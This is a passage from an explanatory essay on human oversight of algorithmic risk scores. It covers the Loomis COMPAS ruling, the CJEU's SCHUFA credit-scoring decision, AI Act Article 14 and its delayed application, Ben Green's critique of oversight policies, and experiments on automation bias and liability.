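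The court rejected these arguments. Loomis had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including his number of arrests, so he could have corrected any mistakes in the answers. But the list could not show him whether COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The court also accepted that including gender made the predictions more accurate.

The court then set limits on what a sentencing judge may do with the score.

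| The score may help a judge decide | The score may not |
|---|---|
| Whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison | Determine whether an offender goes to prison |
| Whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community | Be the deciding factor on that question |
| The conditions of probation or supervision | Determine how severe the sentence is |

The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

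These limits are hard to separate in practice. If a judge decides an offender can't live safely in the community, the usual alternative is prison. Using low scores to keep some offenders out of prison can also deny that chance to offenders with high scores.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to clarify the line by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning observe it and weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. This distinction is difficult to apply. Suppose a judge gives probation to anyone whose risk seems to be below 50%, and estimates one offender's risk at 45%. The judge then sees a score of 60% and moves 40% of the way towards it (a weight of advice of 0.4), to 45 + 0.4 × 15 = 51%. The offender goes to prison because of the score, even though the judge gave it less than half the weight and only considered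 it.

### Five warnings on every report

The Wisconsin Supreme Court also required a written notice in any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score. Besides the limits, it must give five cautions:

- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
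- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wrote that these cautions "will enable sentencing courts to better assess the weight" that a score deserves. It cited no evidence that warnings have this effect, and the experiments give little support for it. A warning about racial bias did not significantly change accuracy in Vaccaro and Waldo's study, and the word "Verify" did not help the students in Skitka's simulator. The warning that did help physicians rated each recommendation separately. Wisconsin's notice is the same on every report, so a judge can't learn from it which scores to doubt or how far to adjust them. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders has no way of knowing whether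 to take zero, one or four points off a Black defendant's score.

The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen the five cautions, although the report did state that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge later said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The judge may have been right, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But a judge can sincerely believe that a score made no difference and be wrong. Green and Chen's participants showed no sign of noticing that a score had changed how they weighed risk.

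Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, would have asked more of judges by requiring them to set out on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. This is closer to a forcing function than a printed notice is, because the judge has to produce something. It could still become a formula, like the standard statement about risk assessment that opened most of the hearings Esthappan observed. The justices might have struggled with the task themselves. Abrahamson recorded that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", yet it had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

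### When the score is itself the decision

In Loomis's case, the company that made the score had no duty to explain it to him. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) puts more responsibility on the maker. A lender refused a German woman, called OQ in the judgment, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit information company. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to name the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

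The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, but if the score was only preparation for a decision by the bank, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

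The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The loan applicant could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

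The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their side, contest the decision and ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court left the German judges to decide whether German law qualified for the second exception.

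The ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave, which Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out is the reason the score counted as a decision. The Wisconsin court accepted a judge's own account of how much the score had mattered, whereas the European court looked at what happened to people with poor scores. The European court's evidence is better but not conclusive, because a bank might have refused many of the same applicants without the score, just as the commissioner in Dane County often agreed with the pretrial tool without seeing it.

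"Draws strongly" also has no numerical threshold. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score presumably meets the test, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 70 does. This gives scoring companies a reason to want lenders to override scores more often, or at least appear to. If loan officers reverse a few refusals at random, the score looks less decisive but the decisions are no better.

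### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act tries to make sure that the person in charge can do the job. It puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness or assist in the administration of justice. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rule on human oversight. Providers must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

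- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 14 is unusual in naming a psychological bias, automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". It mentions in particular systems that inform people's decisions, as risk scores do. But it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency, not that anyone show they resist it. Teaching Skitka's students about automation bias only partly reduced their errors. A provider might try to satisfy this part of the article with a paragraph in the manual, but the experiments suggest this would achieve little.

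The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, weakened a separate, more general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that this knowledge is sufficient.

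The same amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems, so Article 14 does not apply yet. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and *Article 113* of the AI Act now gives two dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Those listed by use in Annex III, such as credit scoring, law enforcement and the administration of justice | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

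The European Union attributed the delay partly to late technical standards, which tell providers how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps updated, reports that the first such standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates will not move if other standards are late.

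According to Legal 500, if a high-risk system is on the market before the act's rules start to apply to it, the act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems used by public authorities have a separate rule. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit score after December 2027 without meeting Article 14. The GDPR still applies to that score, so people in OQ's position can already rely on the SCHUFA ruling.

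### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks rules of this kind rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion and can override the algorithm. The rest ask for "meaningful" oversight, for example by trained people who understand the system.

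Green argues that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack. A ban on fully automated decisions achieves little if an agency can comply by adding an official who approves everything. Letting officials override a score helps only if they know when to do so, and in most experiments they do not. Explanations and training, the usual ways of making oversight meaningful, have not reliably fixed this.

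His second argument is that oversight rules make a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the blame falls on the caseworker or judge who missed it, while the agency that bought the tool and the company that built it can say, as SCHUFA did, that someone else made the final decision.

Green would move the burden to the agency, without concluding that computers should decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

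His first argument is strongest for predictions, where most of the evidence comes from online workers who had little information beyond what the score already used. It is weaker when the score's inputs are wrong. Call screeners in Allegheny County did not blindly follow scores that had missed part of a family's history, because they could look the history up. His argument also does not show that an algorithm would do better alone, and in Dane County the pretrial tool by itself was not clearly better than the judge.

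His remedy is also hard to carry out. Even the Dane County trial, which took years, could hardly have detected a change in crime, and few counties could afford to produce evidence like that before buying a tool. An agency could more easily plant known errors in test files and count how many its staff catch. The count would be weak evidence of how well staff judge risk, but it would show whether they check the inputs as promised.

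### What a person can do for the person affected

Human review can be worth keeping even if officials are poor at spotting bad predictions, because some overrides catch errors and the person affected often knows something the system does not. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because her record shows an unpaid debt that is actually her former husband's. The loan officer could not discover this by thinking about the score, but the applicant can explain it in a minute if somebody is required to listen and has the power to change the result.

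Having a person answer for the decision also matters morally. Someone who loses their liberty or their child because of an official decision can reasonably expect a person to give reasons for it and hear objections. A scoring company that has never met them can explain how it calculated the score, but it can't justify the decision to act on it.

This reply leaves much of Green's case unrefuted. It supports a right to appeal to a person more than a rule that an official must look at every score, and it gives no reason to blame that official for errors that nobody in their position could have found. The official can answer for whether they read the file and listened, but only the agency can answer for choosing a tool that predicts badly or giving its staff five minutes per case.

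### Whether accountability reduces automation bias

If people rely on machines partly to save effort, making them answer for the result might persuade them to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task like the one in Skitka's earlier experiments. They told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part they would have to justify.

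Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the computer had failed to announce and followed fewer of its false instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not have this benefit. An agency that judges caseworkers by how many files they close should therefore not expect that accountability to make them check scores more carefully.

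The result may not extend to professionals or to predictions. When Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots accountable, they found no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft. The students could check the computer against their gauges. A judge has no such check on a prediction, and one who worries about being wrong may choose whichever decision is easier to defend.

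### Whom mock jurors blame

Which decision is easiest to defend depends on how other people assign blame. Researchers have studied this with mock jurors, members of the public who read about a case and say whether they would hold the doctor responsible.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who chose a drug dose with advice from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not get a similar benefit in participants' judgements.

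The first pattern rewards doctors for following the AI when its advice matches ordinary practice. That will usually be good for patients, but it discourages doctors from treating someone differently when they have a sound reason to, since they would have to defend departing from both the AI's advice and ordinary practice. The second pattern gives doctors little legal reason to resist unusual advice. This removes a pressure towards underreliance, but also some protection against unusual advice that is wrong.

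In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, 50% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% did when the AI had found it. The cancer case showed the same pattern with a smaller difference. Participants were not clearly less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed the diagnosis than when the radiologist had used no AI.

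Radiologists who expect this have a reason to report whatever the AI flags, even when they doubt it. Suppose a missed finding causes a radiologist 50 units of trouble if the AI missed it too and 73 if the AI flagged it, in line with these percentages, and a false alarm causes 10. Reporting a finding is then safer for the radiologist once its probability exceeds 10 / (10 + 50), or about 17%, without a flag, and 10 / (10 + 73), or about 12%, with one. A radiologist who puts the probability at 14% after taking the flag into account would report the finding only because ignoring a flag looks bad in court. These values are invented, but any extra blame for ignoring a flag lowers the cut-off. More patients then undergo unnecessary scans and biopsies, and few of them sue over it.

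Information about the AI's errors can weaken this incentive. Bernstein and colleagues told some participants that half of the AI's positive findings were false. In the brain-bleed case, far fewer of these participants sided with the patient against a radiologist who had rejected the AI's finding, but in the cancer case the change was small. Wisconsin gives its warnings to the judge who uses the score, and the study suggests that people who later assess the judge's decision need them too.

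Both experiments used short written cases, and the participants did not hear lawyers or deliberate as a jury. The experiments measured blame, not whether doctors change their behaviour to avoid it. American judges can't normally be sued for their rulings, so the pressure on them comes from voters and the press. A recommendation to release gives them some protection from criticism, while a recommendation to detain makes release riskier for them. In both professions, visible mistakes attract blame, such as missing a bleed that the AI had found or releasing a defendant whom the tool had rated high risk. An unnecessary biopsy or a needless month in jail rarely leads anyone to ask whether the doctor or judge followed the tool too readily.

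A hospital or court could change this by reviewing a random sample of decisions, including those where the official agreed with the score and nothing visibly went wrong. Reviewers would ask whether the official had checked the facts and given reasons that fitted the case. Officials would then have less reason to agree with the score just to protect themselves. They might write longer justifications without thinking harder, so reviewers would also need to check the reasons against the file.
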